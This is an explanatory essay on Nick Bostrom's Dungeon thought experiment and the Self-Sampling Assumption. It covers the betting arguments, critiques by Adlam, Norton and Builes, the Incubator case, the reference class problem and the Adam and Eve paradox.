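# Bostrom's Dungeon thought experiment and the Self-Sampling Assumption

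## What is the Dungeon case, and what is it meant to show?

Dungeon is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about what you should believe about your own position in a world whose contents you already know. It is the first step in his argument for the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), the rule that you should reason as if you were a random sample from a class of observers. Cosmologists use rules of this kind to test theories of an enormous universe, and a well-known argument that humans will die out sooner than most people expect also uses one. So it matters whether a simple case about coloured cells can support such a rule.

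The fullest version of the case is in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, the fourth chapter of Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002). The whole world is a dungeon of one hundred cells, with one prisoner in each, and you are one of the prisoners. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. Every prisoner knows all of this and has to guess the colour of their own cell. Bostrom answers that you should be 90% confident that your cell is blue.

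That 90% is a credence, meaning a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. It describes how confident you should be about your cell's colour, given what you know. It is not a physical chance, because the colour is already fixed.

In Dungeon you face self-locating uncertainty, which is uncertainty about who, where or when you are. It can remain even when you know what the world contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) sets out the standard examples. In one, by John Perry, an amnesiac called Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of Rudolf Lingens and a detailed account of the library, but still does not know who or where he is. In another, by David Lewis, two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and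 throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. A prisoner in Dungeon could be in much the same position. If she had a complete plan of the building, showing the number and colour of every cell, she would be no closer to knowing which cell was hers, because the plan would not mark it.

Dungeon is a little looser than Lewis's case because Bostrom does not make the prisoners amnesiacs. A prisoner who remembers that she is Geraldine Truman also does not know an ordinary fact about the world, namely which cell holds Geraldine Truman. Bostrom's treatment does not depend on this difference, but it does require that nothing the prisoner knows about herself is a clue to the colour of her cell.

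### From one answer to a general rule

Bostrom first argues that you should be 90% confident your cell is blue because 90% of all observers are in blue cells and you have no other relevant information. He reports that most people he had talked to agreed, though this is not survey evidence, and he goes on to support the intuition with arguments about betting.

The same reasoning works with other numbers. If seventy-three cells were blue, the answer would be 73%. Bostrom therefore generalizes that, in cases like this, your credence in having some property should equal the fraction of observers who have it. This principle is based on SSA, which Bostrom states as the rule that one "should reason as if one were a random sample" from "the set of ...". Your reference class is the set of observers from which you regard yourself as randomly drawn. In Dungeon, it is the hundred prisoners.

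Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, is more exact about what the rule does. SSA fixes the values of certain conditional probabilities, those of the form P(I am an observer with such and such properties | the world is such and such). Over a finite reference class whose members all count equally, the recipe is:

P(I have property F | the world is W) = (observers in my reference class in W who have F) ÷ (all observers in my reference class in W)

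In Dungeon, the Self-Sampling Assumption gives you a credence of 90/100 that you are in a blue cell. Further information changes this credence in the ordinary way. Suppose you learn that ten of the people in blue cells have a birthmark on the right calf, and you find that you have none. That leaves ninety people you might be, eighty of them in blue cells, so your credence falls to 80/90, or about 89%.

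SSA does not assign a probability to the world W. If you are unsure which of several worlds is actual, you need separate credences in each of them before you can apply Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising beliefs on new evidence. A rival proposal, the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), affects those credences by treating your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things equal. The number of observers in Dungeon is fixed, so SIA makes no difference there.

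The step from Dungeon to SSA depends heavily on the words "in cases like this". Dungeon has a known number of observers, all alive at the same time and all ignorant of their position, but SSA requires none of these conditions. Changing ninety to seventy-three does not remove them, and Bostrom does not claim that it does. He spends the rest of the chapter arguing for widening the class of cases, to observers who live centuries apart and then, in Incubator, to a world in which a coin toss decides how many observers there are. In *Anthropic Principles*, the third chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, he also calls the wording of SSA preliminary and compares the rule to a ladder that the reader climbs and then kicks away.

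### Where the case appears, and its job there

The case appeared as "Prison" in Bostrom's doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000), with the same hundred cells, colours and answer. The thesis has a slightly different SSA, in which every observer reasons as if drawn from all observers, and "observer" is a technical term for whatever belongs in that set. By the 2001 paper, published in *Synthese*, Bostrom had renamed the case "The Dungeon" and added the reference class to the wording of the rule. *Anthropic Bias* followed in a Routledge series of outstanding dissertations. Bostrom presented the case again, for a wider philosophical readership, in *The Mysteries of Self-Locating Belief and Anthropic Reasoning* (2003).

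Dungeon serves nearly the same purpose in all of these texts. Bostrom supports SSA with scientific applications, which he likens to field observations, and with thought experiments, which are closer to laboratory work because the philosopher can stipulate away every complication. Dungeon is the first of these thought experiments.

The scientific strand starts from a difficulty about very large universes. Bostrom thinks current cosmology gives good reason to believe that the universe is so big and so random that, for every observation a human could make, someone somewhere almost certainly makes it. For instance, black holes emit radiation at random, so there is a tiny probability that one will emit a human brain in any given state, including one with the experience of reading a dial that does not exist. If there are infinitely many black holes, this is certain to happen somewhere.

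Two theories of such a universe might differ on the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. On one, it is about 2.7 kelvin, which is what astronomers measure. On the other, it is 3.1 kelvin. If the evidence is only that somebody observes 2.7 kelvin, both theories give it a probability of about 1, so by Bayes' theorem it favours neither. The same problem would affect every pair of theories about a universe of this size, and astronomical observations could never help us choose between them. Bostrom considers this absurd, because cosmologists do revise such theories in light of what they observe.

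In *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science*, the fifth chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom's remedy is to state the evidence more fully. We know that *we* observe 2.7 kelvin, not just that someone does. If the 2.7 theory is right, almost everyone who takes the measurement properly gets that reading. If the 3.1 theory is right, only a tiny minority does, made up of deluded brains and people in freakish places. These are only fractions of observers, so to conclude that *our* reading is more probable on the 2.7 theory, we need a rule that turns fractions into probabilities. SSA is such a rule. Bostrom thought the point important enough for its own paper, *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* (2002).

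Dungeon involves the same step without the astronomy. A prisoner knows what fraction of observers are in blue cells and has to decide how probable it is that she is in one.

Dungeon also doesn't settle whether to count places or people, because each cell holds exactly one prisoner. Since 90% of the cells are blue and 90% of the observers are in blue cells, both counts give the same answer. Bostrom separates the two with another example. On one theory, there are a hundred universes, of which ninety are lifeless, nine hold a million observers each, and one holds a billion. The nine smaller populations add up to nine million, so about 99% of all observers live in the most crowded universe, and Bostrom concludes that on this theory you should expect to find yourself there. He supports this with an analogy. If you wake up blindfolded and wonder whether you are on land or at sea, the sea's greater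 area is no reason to think you are at sea, because most people are on land. Counting people seems right, but it is a further judgement.

### SSA and the principle of indifference

A prisoner can also reach 90% without SSA, by using the older and more modest principle of indifference. This is the rule that possibilities you have no reason to tell apart deserve equal credence. She has no reason to think she is in one particular cell rather than another, so each of the hundred cells gets a credence of 1/100, and the ninety blue ones add up to 90%.

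In a footnote to the case, Bostrom concedes that a "relatively innocuous version" of the indifference principle "would also do the trick in Dungeon". He seems to have added this concession late. In a draft of the thesis dated 15 June 2000, he wrote only that other principles might lead to the same advice. He named the indifference principle as an example in the version that the examiners approved on 3 July.

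Bostrom nevertheless holds that SSA goes further than the indifference principle, mainly because the indifference principle is about what to believe while you do not know certain facts. SSA is supposed to supply its conditional probabilities even to someone who was never in doubt about who or where they are. The Doomsday argument, which concerns human survival, illustrates the difference. In Bostrom's version, about 60 billion humans have lived before you, and you compare two hypotheses: that there will have been 200 billion humans in total, or 200 trillion. You begin with a credence of 5% in the smaller number. Under SSA, the probability of having your particular birth rank is one in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and one in 200 trillion on the second, a thousand times less. Bayes' theorem then raises your credence in the smaller total to 98%.

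You knew your approximate birth rank the whole time you did this. If you had to stop regarding yourself as a random sample once you knew your position, you could not begin the calculation, and SSA would be only what Bostrom calls a "fairly toothless version of the principle of indifference". Bostrom replies that a ball drawn from an urn is still a random sample after you have read its number, because the number is new information about the sample.

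Another of Bostrom's reasons concerns the reference class. When the population size is uncertain, SSA can give different answers depending on whether your reference class includes, say, a Neanderthal or a gifted chimpanzee, even though you know you are neither. The indifference principle is about possibilities you cannot tell apart, so it doesn't obviously apply here. Bostrom also thinks the principle is unstable because it depends on what counts as a "reason" to prefer one hypothesis to another. If any subjective inclination counts, the principle has almost no content, but if only objective statistics count, it leads to contradictions.

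None of these considerations comes from Dungeon, where the prisoners are ignorant of their position, the population is fixed, and nobody is a borderline observer. Any support the case gives to SSA, it gives equally to the mild indifference principle, and Bostrom relies on later thought experiments to separate them. The mild principle is also disputed. Adlam's *Against Self-Location* (2024) denies that indifference is an a priori principle of rationality. But in *Anthropic Principles*, Bostrom considers it enough if many intelligent people find on reflection that their own credences fit SSA, whether or not rationality strictly requires it.

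### How the prisoners came to their cells

Bostrom deliberately does not explain how the prisoners in Dungeon got there. The astrophysicist Richard Gott had earlier proposed a principle on which your location among intelligent observers is "picked at random". Bostrom objected that this phrase suggests a physical process, as if God had thrown darts at a map of the universe and put a soul wherever a dart landed. He wanted a rule that did not depend on such a process, since there is no evidence of one.

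Bostrom allows the prisoners almost any history. They may have drawn tickets from an urn and been led blindfolded to their cells, or chosen their own cells before a wheel of fortune settled which ones would be blue. They may have been there since birth, or since the beginning of the universe, or the laws of nature may determine exactly who sits where. In every case, Bostrom says a prisoner should be 90% confident that her cell is blue, provided she knows nothing about her history that would reveal the colour. If the cells were assigned by urn, she can point to a 90% physical chance that someone in her position ended up in a blue cell. If she has been in her cell since the beginning of the universe, she has only her ignorance and the number of cells of each colour, and critics of the argument doubt that these are enough to justify the answer.

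## Why should a prisoner be 90% confident of a blue cell?

In *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom defends 90% confidence mainly by asking how the prisoners would fare if they had to bet. Suppose each of them bets at even stakes on the colour of her own cell. If everyone bets on blue, ninety win and ten lose. This looks better than having everyone toss a coin to decide, in which case only about fifty win, roughly forty-five in blue cells and five in red cells.

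This doesn't yet show that the prisoner's confidence should be 90% in particular. At even stakes, a prisoner who is 51% confident of blue places the same bet as one who is 99% confident, so the two win equally often. Bostrom also admits a more basic gap in the argument, which is that a betting rule can produce more winners than its rivals without being rational for anyone to follow. His example is a rule that lists the correct bet for each prisoner by name, with Harry Smith betting on red, Geraldine Truman on blue, and so on. All hundred prisoners win if they follow it.

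Bostrom considers such a rule cheating. There are 2^100 ways to pair a hundred names with two colours, and nothing the prisoners know would let them pick out the right one. Averaged over all these lists, the success rate is 50%. Even if the prisoners considered only lists with exactly ninety blues and ten reds, the average would be 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), below the 90% they would achieve if everyone bet on blue. A prisoner who used the perfect list would have been lucky, whereas one who bets on blue is using her knowledge of how many cells there are of each colour. But a plain average gives every list the same weight, and a critic of indifference can ask what justifies this.

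Bostrom then imagines raising the number of blue cells one at a time from 90 to 100, when each prisoner can deduce that her cell is blue. Her confidence should plausibly rise towards certainty as the number of blue cells increases. SSA implies this, but so do other rules. A prisoner who squared the fraction of cells that are blue would be 81% confident with 90 blue cells, 98% confident with 99, and certain with 100. The series counts against staying at 50% until every cell is blue, but it doesn't establish that a prisoner should be exactly 90% confident with 90.

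A simpler rule, being certain that your cell is the majority colour, also wins 90% of even-stakes bets, but Bostrom rejects it for two reasons. First, ten prisoners will step outside and see that their cells are red. If they gave red a probability of zero, Bayes' theorem can never raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Second, each prisoner would be willing to stake £1,000 to win a penny. If they all did, the ninety in blue cells would win 90p in total and the ten in red cells would lose £10,000.

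### The price of a ticket

The argument that does pick out 90% assumes that all the prisoners should have the same credence, since their evidence doesn't differ in any relevant way. If a prisoner's credence in blue is 0.95, a ticket that pays £1 if her cell is blue is worth 95p to her, and she will buy or sell it at that price. An outsider who knows how many cells are blue can choose whether to buy from or sell to all hundred prisoners.

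| Shared credence in blue | Trade each prisoner accepts | Cash at the start | Settlement of the 90 winning tickets | Result for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | buys at 95p | −£95 | +£90 | −£5 |
| 0.90 | buys at 90p | −£90 | +£90 | £0 |
| 0.50 | sells at 50p | +£50 | −£90 | −£40 |

If the prisoners hold any credence other than 0.9, the outsider is certain to profit from them as a group. If seventy-three cells were blue, only a credence of 0.73 would prevent this, so the credence that avoids a certain loss always matches SSA.

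The argument resembles a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees one person a loss. But in Dungeon only the group is sure to lose. When the tickets cost 95p, ninety prisoners make 5p each and ten lose 95p each, so any given prisoner may well come out ahead. It is unclear why she should mind that the group loses £5 overall.

Bostrom also argues that a single prisoner who repeats the experiment many times and bets against a shrewd outsider can avoid an expected loss only by betting at 90% odds. His 2001 paper says that in the long run she will probably find herself in a blue cell in 90% of the cases. Over 1,000 rounds, that would be about 900 times, so tickets that cost 95p and pay £1 for a blue cell would cost her £950 and return about £900. This assumes that something moves her between rounds. If she went back to the same cell every time, she would be in a blue cell either always or never.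 The original case has no reshuffling, so the repeated bet supports 90% confidence only if she may treat her one stay as typical of a reshuffled series.

### Whose winnings count?

Emily Adlam, a philosopher of physics at Chapman University, criticizes these betting arguments and mentions Dungeon by name in *Against Self-Location*, which is due to appear in volume 78 of the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. Her criticism depends on a distinction between superficial and pure self-locating uncertainty.

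Your uncertainty is superficial if the positions you might occupy belong to different possible worlds (complete ways things could be). Suppose you wake without an alarm and wonder whether it is six or seven o'clock. In one possible world you woke at six, and in another you woke at seven. Your biology determined which, so you can base your credences on what you know about that process. Somebody else could also wonder when you woke.

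Your uncertainty about your position is pure if all the positions you might occupy belong to the same possible world. In *Questioning Self-Location*, Adlam imagines an experiment that destroys your body and leaves seven duplicates, each with hair dyed a different colour of the rainbow. When you wake, you don't know your hair colour. All seven duplicates exist, and no process assigned you to one of them. An outsider with a full description of the experiment has nothing left to find out, but you still don't know which duplicate you are.

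Adlam treats Dungeon as a case of pure uncertainty. The collective argument recommends the credence that leaves the hundred prisoners best off in total, yet people who bet usually care about their own winnings. A defender might answer that a prisoner who can't tell herself apart from the others has no way to favour herself, so the total is all she can aim at. Adlam replies that she could aim at a weighted total instead. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the weights she puts on the different prisoners' winnings, the best betting credence in being prisoner *i* is

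pᵢ = cᵢ ÷ (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀₀)

Equal weights give a probability of 1/100 for being each prisoner and 90% for being in a blue cell. If the prisoners instead care nine times as much about money won or lost in a red cell, the ten red-cell prisoners have a total weight of 90, the same as the ninety blue-cell prisoners, and the best betting credence is 1/2. If everyone buys a ticket at 50p, the weighted gains and losses are both £45. If everyone buys at 90p, the weighted gains are only £9 and the weighted losses are £81, so on this scale an outsider can exploit prisoners who bet with a credence of 90%.

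There can be sensible reasons for unequal weights. If the red-haired duplicate is about to die, she will have no use for her winnings, and the seven might prefer bets that benefit the other six. Adlam argues that rationality doesn't determine whom you should care about. In an ordinary bet, your goal doesn't determine the odds. Even if you want to win as much as possible betting on a die, you still have to throw it or study it to learn how often it lands on six. In a pure case, there is nothing left to discover once you have chosen the weights, so Adlam concludes that the credence is only a record of how much you care about each person.

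She also has a reply to the repeated bet. To follow one prisoner through many rounds, we need a way to identify her other than by her current cell, for instance as the person who won in the previous round. But then we can ask which cell that person is in now, and the uncertainty is superficial. In a pure case, nobody has a track record because each person sees only one outcome, and a single outcome can favour only a credence of 1 or 0.

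Adlam also answers the argument from the rising number of blue cells, using an example about simulated people. Applied to Dungeon, her reply is that a prisoner in an all-blue building can be certain of an impersonal claim, that nobody with her evidence is in a red cell. That claim is false if even one cell is red, so certainty in the all-blue case does not require confidence to rise gradually as the number of blue cells increases. This position is consistent but hard to accept, because it allows a prisoner in a building with ninety-nine blue cells and one red one to be confident that hers is the red one.

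Bostrom's prisoners have names, which makes it hard to apply Adlam's objection to Dungeon as he describes it. Adlam holds that pure uncertainty requires everyone in the reference class to be subjectively identical, with nothing in their experience to distinguish them. In one of her examples, two duplicates have different hair dyes, one of which stings. The duplicate with sore eyes can ask whether the person with sore eyes has blue hair, and that is enough to make her uncertainty superficial. Geraldine Truman, a prisoner, can likewise ask whether Geraldine Truman is in a blue cell. She is in a blue cell in some possible worlds and a red one in others, and a guard who had never met her could wonder which. By Adlam's own definition, then, the uncertainty in the original case seems to be superficial, and her objection applies only to a modified Dungeon with a hundred indistinguishable amnesiacs.

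This only partly helps Bostrom. Geraldine's credence is now about an ordinary fact, so it doesn't merely measure whom she cares about. But the group's certain loss is still not hers. Adlam says that in superficial cases, credences should reflect, as far as possible, the process that put the person where she is, and Bostrom doesn't say how Geraldine ended up in her cell.

### Does the answer need a random allocation?

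In *Beyond the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom defends his view that the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) doesn't require a physical lottery. George Sowers had objected that real random sampling requires every result to be equally probable at the time of sampling. Bostrom answers that the sampling in SSA is only a metaphor. SSA prescribes a prior credence, meaning one you hold before taking in evidence about your position, and if that credence is acceptable on reflection, the absence of a physical lottery is no objection. For example, a prisoner who knows neither the day she was created nor her cell number can't use a fixed link between the two.

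The philosopher of science John Norton disagrees. In *Cosmic Confusions* (2010), he argues that evidence warrants probabilities only when some fact about the case supplies them. For example, the ace of hearts has a probability of 1/52 only if somebody shuffles the deck of fifty-two cards and deals one. Norton criticizes SSA for imposing probabilities where the evidence is neutral. Giving a hypothesis a probability of 1/100 means giving its negation 99/100, which is how we would describe strong evidence against the hypothesis, but neutral evidence is not evidence against anything.

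Norton proposes that completely neutral evidence gives the same support, which he writes as I, to every claim it leaves open. One of his derivations uses two conditions: neutral evidence supports a claim and its negation equally, and a claim has at least as much support as any claim that entails it. Suppose that in Dungeon cell 1 is blue and cell 100 is red. If you are in cell 1, you are not in cell 100, so "cell 1" has at most as much support as "not cell 100", which has the same support as "cell 100". The same reasoning works in reverse, so "cell 1", "cell 100" and "not cell 100" all have equal support. "Blue" must have this support too, because "cell 1" entails it and it entails "not cell 100". "Blue" and "red" therefore both have the value I, even though ninety of the cells are blue.

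Norton's claim that the prisoner's evidence is completely neutral is doubtful, because it would mean that the evidence supports her being in cell 1 exactly as well as it supports her being somewhere in the other ninety-nine. His main example, the value of Planck's constant in other universes, suits the idea much better. We know nothing about that value, and we get different answers depending on whether we treat equal ranges of the constant or equal ranges of its square alike. Dungeon, by contrast, has a definite list of cells, with one person in each. Norton also objects that SSA could count people, minutes of experience, groups or civilizations, but in Dungeon the choice makes little difference, at least if the prisoners live equally long.

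The unshuffled deck is harder to dismiss. Norton allows that facts other than physical chances can warrant probabilities, such as the presence of a bookmaker who will exploit incoherent odds. If the prisoners really faced the ticket seller, that might oblige them to obey the probability calculus, but it wouldn't oblige them to choose 90%, since a prisoner who gives blue 95% and red 5% also obeys the calculus. Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, make a similar point about a jar in which 43 of 100 marbles are red. The fraction of red marbles is 43%, but until someone picks a marble, there is nothing for 43% to be the probability of. Their target is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every outcome of a measurement occurs and nothing selects one of them.

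Adlam adds an argument from Bertrand's paradox, the problem that the principle of indifference gives different answers depending on how you divide up the possibilities. If you divide the results of a die roll into "one" and "not one", indifference gives "one" a probability of 1/2. We can correct this for an ordinary die by studying how people throw it and counting the results. The division into six faces works well because it matches the symmetries of the throw. A pure self-locating case has no throw to study, and one could divide the possibilities by person or by body mass. If one of five duplicates had half of their total mass, dividing by mass would give you a credence of 1/2 that you are that duplicate, instead of 1/5. Adlam sees nothing that could make one division correct.

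In *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, David Builes defends the division by person by considering two duplicates in two indistinguishable rooms. Each could consistently be 28.1% confident of being in the first room, but only 1/2 seems non-arbitrary. He argues that if you favour the first room, your duplicate will too, since she has the same evidence. If the person in the second room is about to be tortured, each of you will think the other is more likely to be the victim, which is a strange disagreement between two people with identical evidence. Adlam replies that this is a fault only if the evidence permits just one credence, which is the point in dispute.

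Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that principles like this confuse risk, where you know the odds, with uncertainty, where you don't. An alternative is to have a range of credences instead of a single number. Builes responds that any particular range is as arbitrary as a particular number, and that with the full range from 0 to 1, on the usual interpretation, you would be no more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that you are in the first room. I find it telling that Geraldine falls outside his principle as well.

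 It compares positions within one possible world, and in each world only one position, that of Geraldine Truman, fits what she knows.

In a more recent draft paper, *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues explore replacing indifference with a biased rule. They worry that the universe may contain far more short-lived, hallucinating brains with your evidence than ordinary people. Indifference would then force you either to doubt the cosmology or to conclude that you are hallucinating. Their rule assigns a lower prior credence to being a deceived observer than to being an undeceived one in the same world, and otherwise treats observers equally.

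This rule doesn't change the answer in Dungeon, where nobody is deceived. If the ten red-cell prisoners were hallucinating and the rule gave each of them a tenth of the normal weight, together they would count as one person against ninety, and the credence in blue would rise to 90/91, or about 99%.

The bias also has costs, which Dogramaci and colleagues set out at length:

- **Chance.** One undeceived person lives on Monday, and then someone tosses a fair coin. Heads creates a deceived person on Tuesday, and tails creates an undeceived one. If the bias is combined with SSA, and deceived people get a tenth of the normal weight, a person who knows it is Monday should be 20/31, or about 65%, confident that the coin will land heads. A version based on SIA avoids this.
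- **Foresight.** You are about to open your eyes and know that you will see a red wall, with a tiny chance that trick lighting is responsible. On either version, opening your eyes makes you more confident that the lighting is normal, although you knew exactly what you would see. You could raise your confidence just by choosing to look.
- **Definition.** It is natural to call someone deceived if the credences that are rational on her evidence are inaccurate. But the theory is supposed to tell us which credences are rational, so the definition is circular.

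These difficulties give some indirect support to indifference, though the draft does not choose between the two views.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, defend assigning equal probabilities without assuming a random mechanism. They compare the case to the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show prize is behind one of three doors. A contestant can reasonably start by giving each door a probability of 1/3, even if she doesn't believe that anyone placed the prize at random, because she knows nothing that favours one door over another. To avoid imagining a person who has forgotten who she is, Brewer and colleagues describe a professor who writes a program to analyse its user's memories. If there are N observers, the professor can't predict which of them will be using it.

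The comparison works for Geraldine because her location, like the prize's, is definite but unknown to the person guessing it. If the contestant may start by giving each door 1/3, it is hard to see why Geraldine may not give each cell 1/100 and blue 90%. Norton's requirement, applied strictly, would rule out both. However, the contestant can pick her door by rolling a die, which gives her a real one-in-three chance wherever the prize is, while Geraldine can't pick her cell.

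The game-show comparison is less helpful for a hundred indistinguishable amnesiacs. Somebody put the prize behind a door, so Adlam can treat 1/3 as a first guess about how they chose the door, which anyone could correct by watching enough episodes. No number of episodes would show an amnesiac which prisoner she was likely to be. Her 90% confidence depends on the judgement that she should give equal credence to positions she cannot tell apart, which Builes accepts and Adlam does not.

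## How does the argument reach worlds whose population is unknown?

A prisoner in Dungeon knows how many people exist, and all of them are alive at once. The Doomsday argument works only if SSA also holds when neither condition is met. Bostrom therefore extends the case in steps, taking the first two from John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph and the Doomsday argument's best-known defender.

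In Leslie's Emeralds, which Bostrom quotes in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, the observers live at different times. Experimenters give emeralds to three people in one century and to five thousand others several centuries later. You have an emerald but don't know which century you are in. Leslie says you should bet on the later one, because if everyone with an emerald bet on the earlier century, three would win and five thousand would lose. SSA gives the later century a credence of 5,000/5,003, or about 99.94%. The arguments for 90% in Dungeon and the objections to them also apply here, because the arithmetic is the same even if some of the people are dead or unborn.

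In Leslie's second case, Two Batches, planners decide to rear three humans of one sex in one century and five thousand of the other sex many centuries later. You know that you are one of these people and that you are female, but not which sex the planners chose for the large batch. If the two plans seemed equally likely beforehand, SSA implies that you should be 5,000/5,003 confident that the large batch is female. Leslie anticipates and rejects the objection that a woman with female genes was bound to find herself female on either plan. Bostrom concludes that a reference class can include both sexes and, from similar examples, that it can include people who differ in height, wealth or temperament.

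Two Batches also differs from Dungeon in that the woman is uncertain about what the planners decided, which is an ordinary fact about the world, and her evidence is a trait she has always known she had. But there are 5,003 people under either plan. If they all bet that the large batch shares their own sex, 5,000 will be right and three will be wrong, whatever the planners chose.

### A coin decides how many people exist

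In Incubator, the population is uncertain. At this point in the argument, Bostrom's thesis has a section called "God's Coin Toss", and he gave the case a dungeon setting in 2001. The world contains a hundred cells, numbered on the outside from 1 to 100, and a machine that does not count as an observer. The machine creates one person in cell 1 and then tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the machine stops. If it lands heads, the machine creates one person in each of the other ninety-nine cells. Everyone knows this. Some time after the toss, you find yourself in a cell whose number you can't see.

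Bostrom says your credence in tails should be 1/2 at this stage, because the coin is fair. If it landed tails, you must be in cell 1. If it landed heads, you are one of a hundred people who can't tell which cell they are in, so your credence in cell 1 is 1/100. This last figure comes from the same reasoning as the 90% in Dungeon. You then step outside and see the number 1. By Bayes' theorem:

P(tails | cell 1) = (1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101

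You are now about 99% confident that the coin landed tails. This is a much larger claim than Dungeon's, because you are treating your own position as evidence about how a fair coin landed. A prisoner who steps out of a blue cell learns something about herself but nothing new about the dungeon. Yet the machine fills cell 1 on either outcome, so an outsider who hears only that somebody is in cell 1 has no reason to change the probability of tails from 1/2.

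The Doomsday argument has the same form, but your birth rank replaces the cell number and an early end to humanity replaces tails. Somebody has your rank under either hypothesis, just as somebody is in cell 1 whichever way the coin lands. In *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) describes raising his estimate of the risk of extinction within five centuries from about 5% to 40% after weighing the dangers in light of this argument.

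Bostrom supports the Incubator calculation by comparing it to an urn. Suppose a fair coin determines whether an urn holds one ball or a hundred numbered balls. If you draw ball 1, you should be 100/101 confident that it was the only ball. Mark Greenberg sets out two conditions for such an inference in *Apocalypse not just now*, his review of Leslie's book in the London Review of Books. Every ball must have an equal chance of selection, and the ball you draw must be one that would certainly have been in the urn if it held the smaller number. Suppose, in his example, that the urn holds either 10 or 100 balls and you draw ball 3. You learn nothing about the total if balls 11 to 100 are heavy and sink out of reach, or if the smaller set could have been any ten of the hundred.

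It is doubtful that Incubator meets these conditions. Nobody draws a prisoner at random, so the first condition holds only if SSA is already a reasonable way to think, which Norton disputes. The second condition holds for the position, because somebody is in cell 1 either way, but it may not hold for you. Suppose you are on a list of a hundred possible people. On heads the machine creates them all and assigns the cells at random, and on tails it creates only one, chosen at random, in cell 1. Before the toss, your chance of ending up in cell 1 is 1/100 on either outcome, so being there favours neither. SSA avoids this result by taking your existence for granted and starting from a probability of 1/2 for each outcome. The main dispute between SSA and SIA is over whether this is legitimate.

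The betting record from Dungeon doesn't settle whether SSA applies when the population is unknown. If someone ran a thousand incubators, tails would have come up for about half the people in cell 1, and any of them who bet at 99% would do badly. A defender of SSA can reply that a thousand incubators would make a different world, with a nearly predictable population, in which SSA gives a probability of about 1/2. That is correct, but it means that no run of similar cases supports the figure of 100/101.

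### Why not stay at one half?

The obvious alternative is to be 50% confident of tails both before and after you see the number. David Lewis's Principal Principle, that your credence should match a known physical chance, seems to support this. But the principle doesn't apply if you have other relevant information, and Bostrom argues that you do.

Bostrom makes the argument with a smaller version of Incubator. If the coin lands tails, the machine makes one room containing a man with a black beard. If it lands heads, the machine also makes a second room containing a man with a white beard. The rooms are dark at first, so nobody knows the colour of his own beard until the lights come on.

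A man who sees a white beard can be certain that the coin landed heads. While he is still in the dark, his credence in heads must be an average of what it would be after each discovery, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is:

P(heads) = P(heads | black) × P(black) + 1 × P(white)

If white is possible and he isn't already certain of heads, seeing white would raise his confidence in heads, so seeing black must lower it for the equation to balance. Under SSA, it does. In the dark, his credence is 1/2 for heads and 3/4 for a black beard. Seeing a black beard lowers his credence in heads to 1/3, and 1/3 × 3/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. If his credence stayed at 1/2 after he saw a black beard, the right-hand side would be 5/8.

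This is a good argument against staying at the same credence, but it doesn't show that the final credence should be below 1/2. For that, Bostrom also has to assume that the man starts at 1/2. Someone who starts at 2/3, as SIA recommends, can drop to exactly 1/2 on seeing a black beard without incoherence. To get exactly 1/3, Bostrom must further assume that, if the coin landed heads, the man is equally likely to be either of the two.

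The argument also relies on a period of darkness. To apply the result to the Doomsday argument, you have to reason as though you had once not known your birth rank.

### Who counts as an observer?

So far, every candidate for the reference class has been a person who could wonder about their position. Bostrom tests the limits of the class by putting other things in the cells. Suppose ten of the blue cells in Dungeon hold polar bears instead of people. You know you aren't a bear, so you exclude those cells, as you did with the birthmarked prisoners, and again get 80/90. The answer is the same whether or not bears count as observers.

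Suppose that, in the two-room Incubator, heads would put a rock in the second room instead of a white-bearded man. You learn that you are the man in Room 1. Bostrom says your credence in heads should be 1/2, not the 1/3 that SSA gives when the second room would hold a man. You could not have found yourself being a rock, and a rock can't place a bet or hold a mistaken belief. Your own room is the same in both versions, which differ only in what heads would put in the second room.

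In general, if heads would add *n* members of your reference class, SSA gives the person in the first room or cell this credence in tails:

P(tails | first cell) = (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

The probability of tails is 1/2 if heads adds a rock, 2/3 if it adds one man, and 100/101 if it adds ninety-nine prisoners. Who counts as an observer therefore matters when the population varies with the hypothesis. If heads would instead fill cells 2 to 100 with gifted chimpanzees, you should be 99% confident of tails if they belong in your reference class, but only 50% confident if they don't. Bostrom lists other doubtful cases, including people who don't know about the experiment, people who could apply SSA but don't think of it, and superintelligent computers. The thought experiments in his fourth chapter don't settle these cases. Deciding who belongs in the reference class is known as the reference class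 problem, and Dungeon doesn't help with it because the number of prisoners is fixed.

### Eve's pregnancy and Adam's deer

The simplest policy would be to count every intelligent observer who ever lives. Bostrom illustrates the consequences with a story about Adam and Eve in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, the ninth chapter of *Anthropic Bias*. They are the first two humans, and they know that if Eve has a child, they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry about pregnancy. If Eve conceives, they will be the first two of more than two billion people, which has a probability of less than one in a billion under SSA. If she doesn't, they are certain to be among the first two, because there will be no one else. Even if the ordinary chance of pregnancy is 1/2, Bayes' theorem reduces Eve's credence in it to less than one in a billion. No amount of medical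 evidence about human reproduction would change this noticeably.

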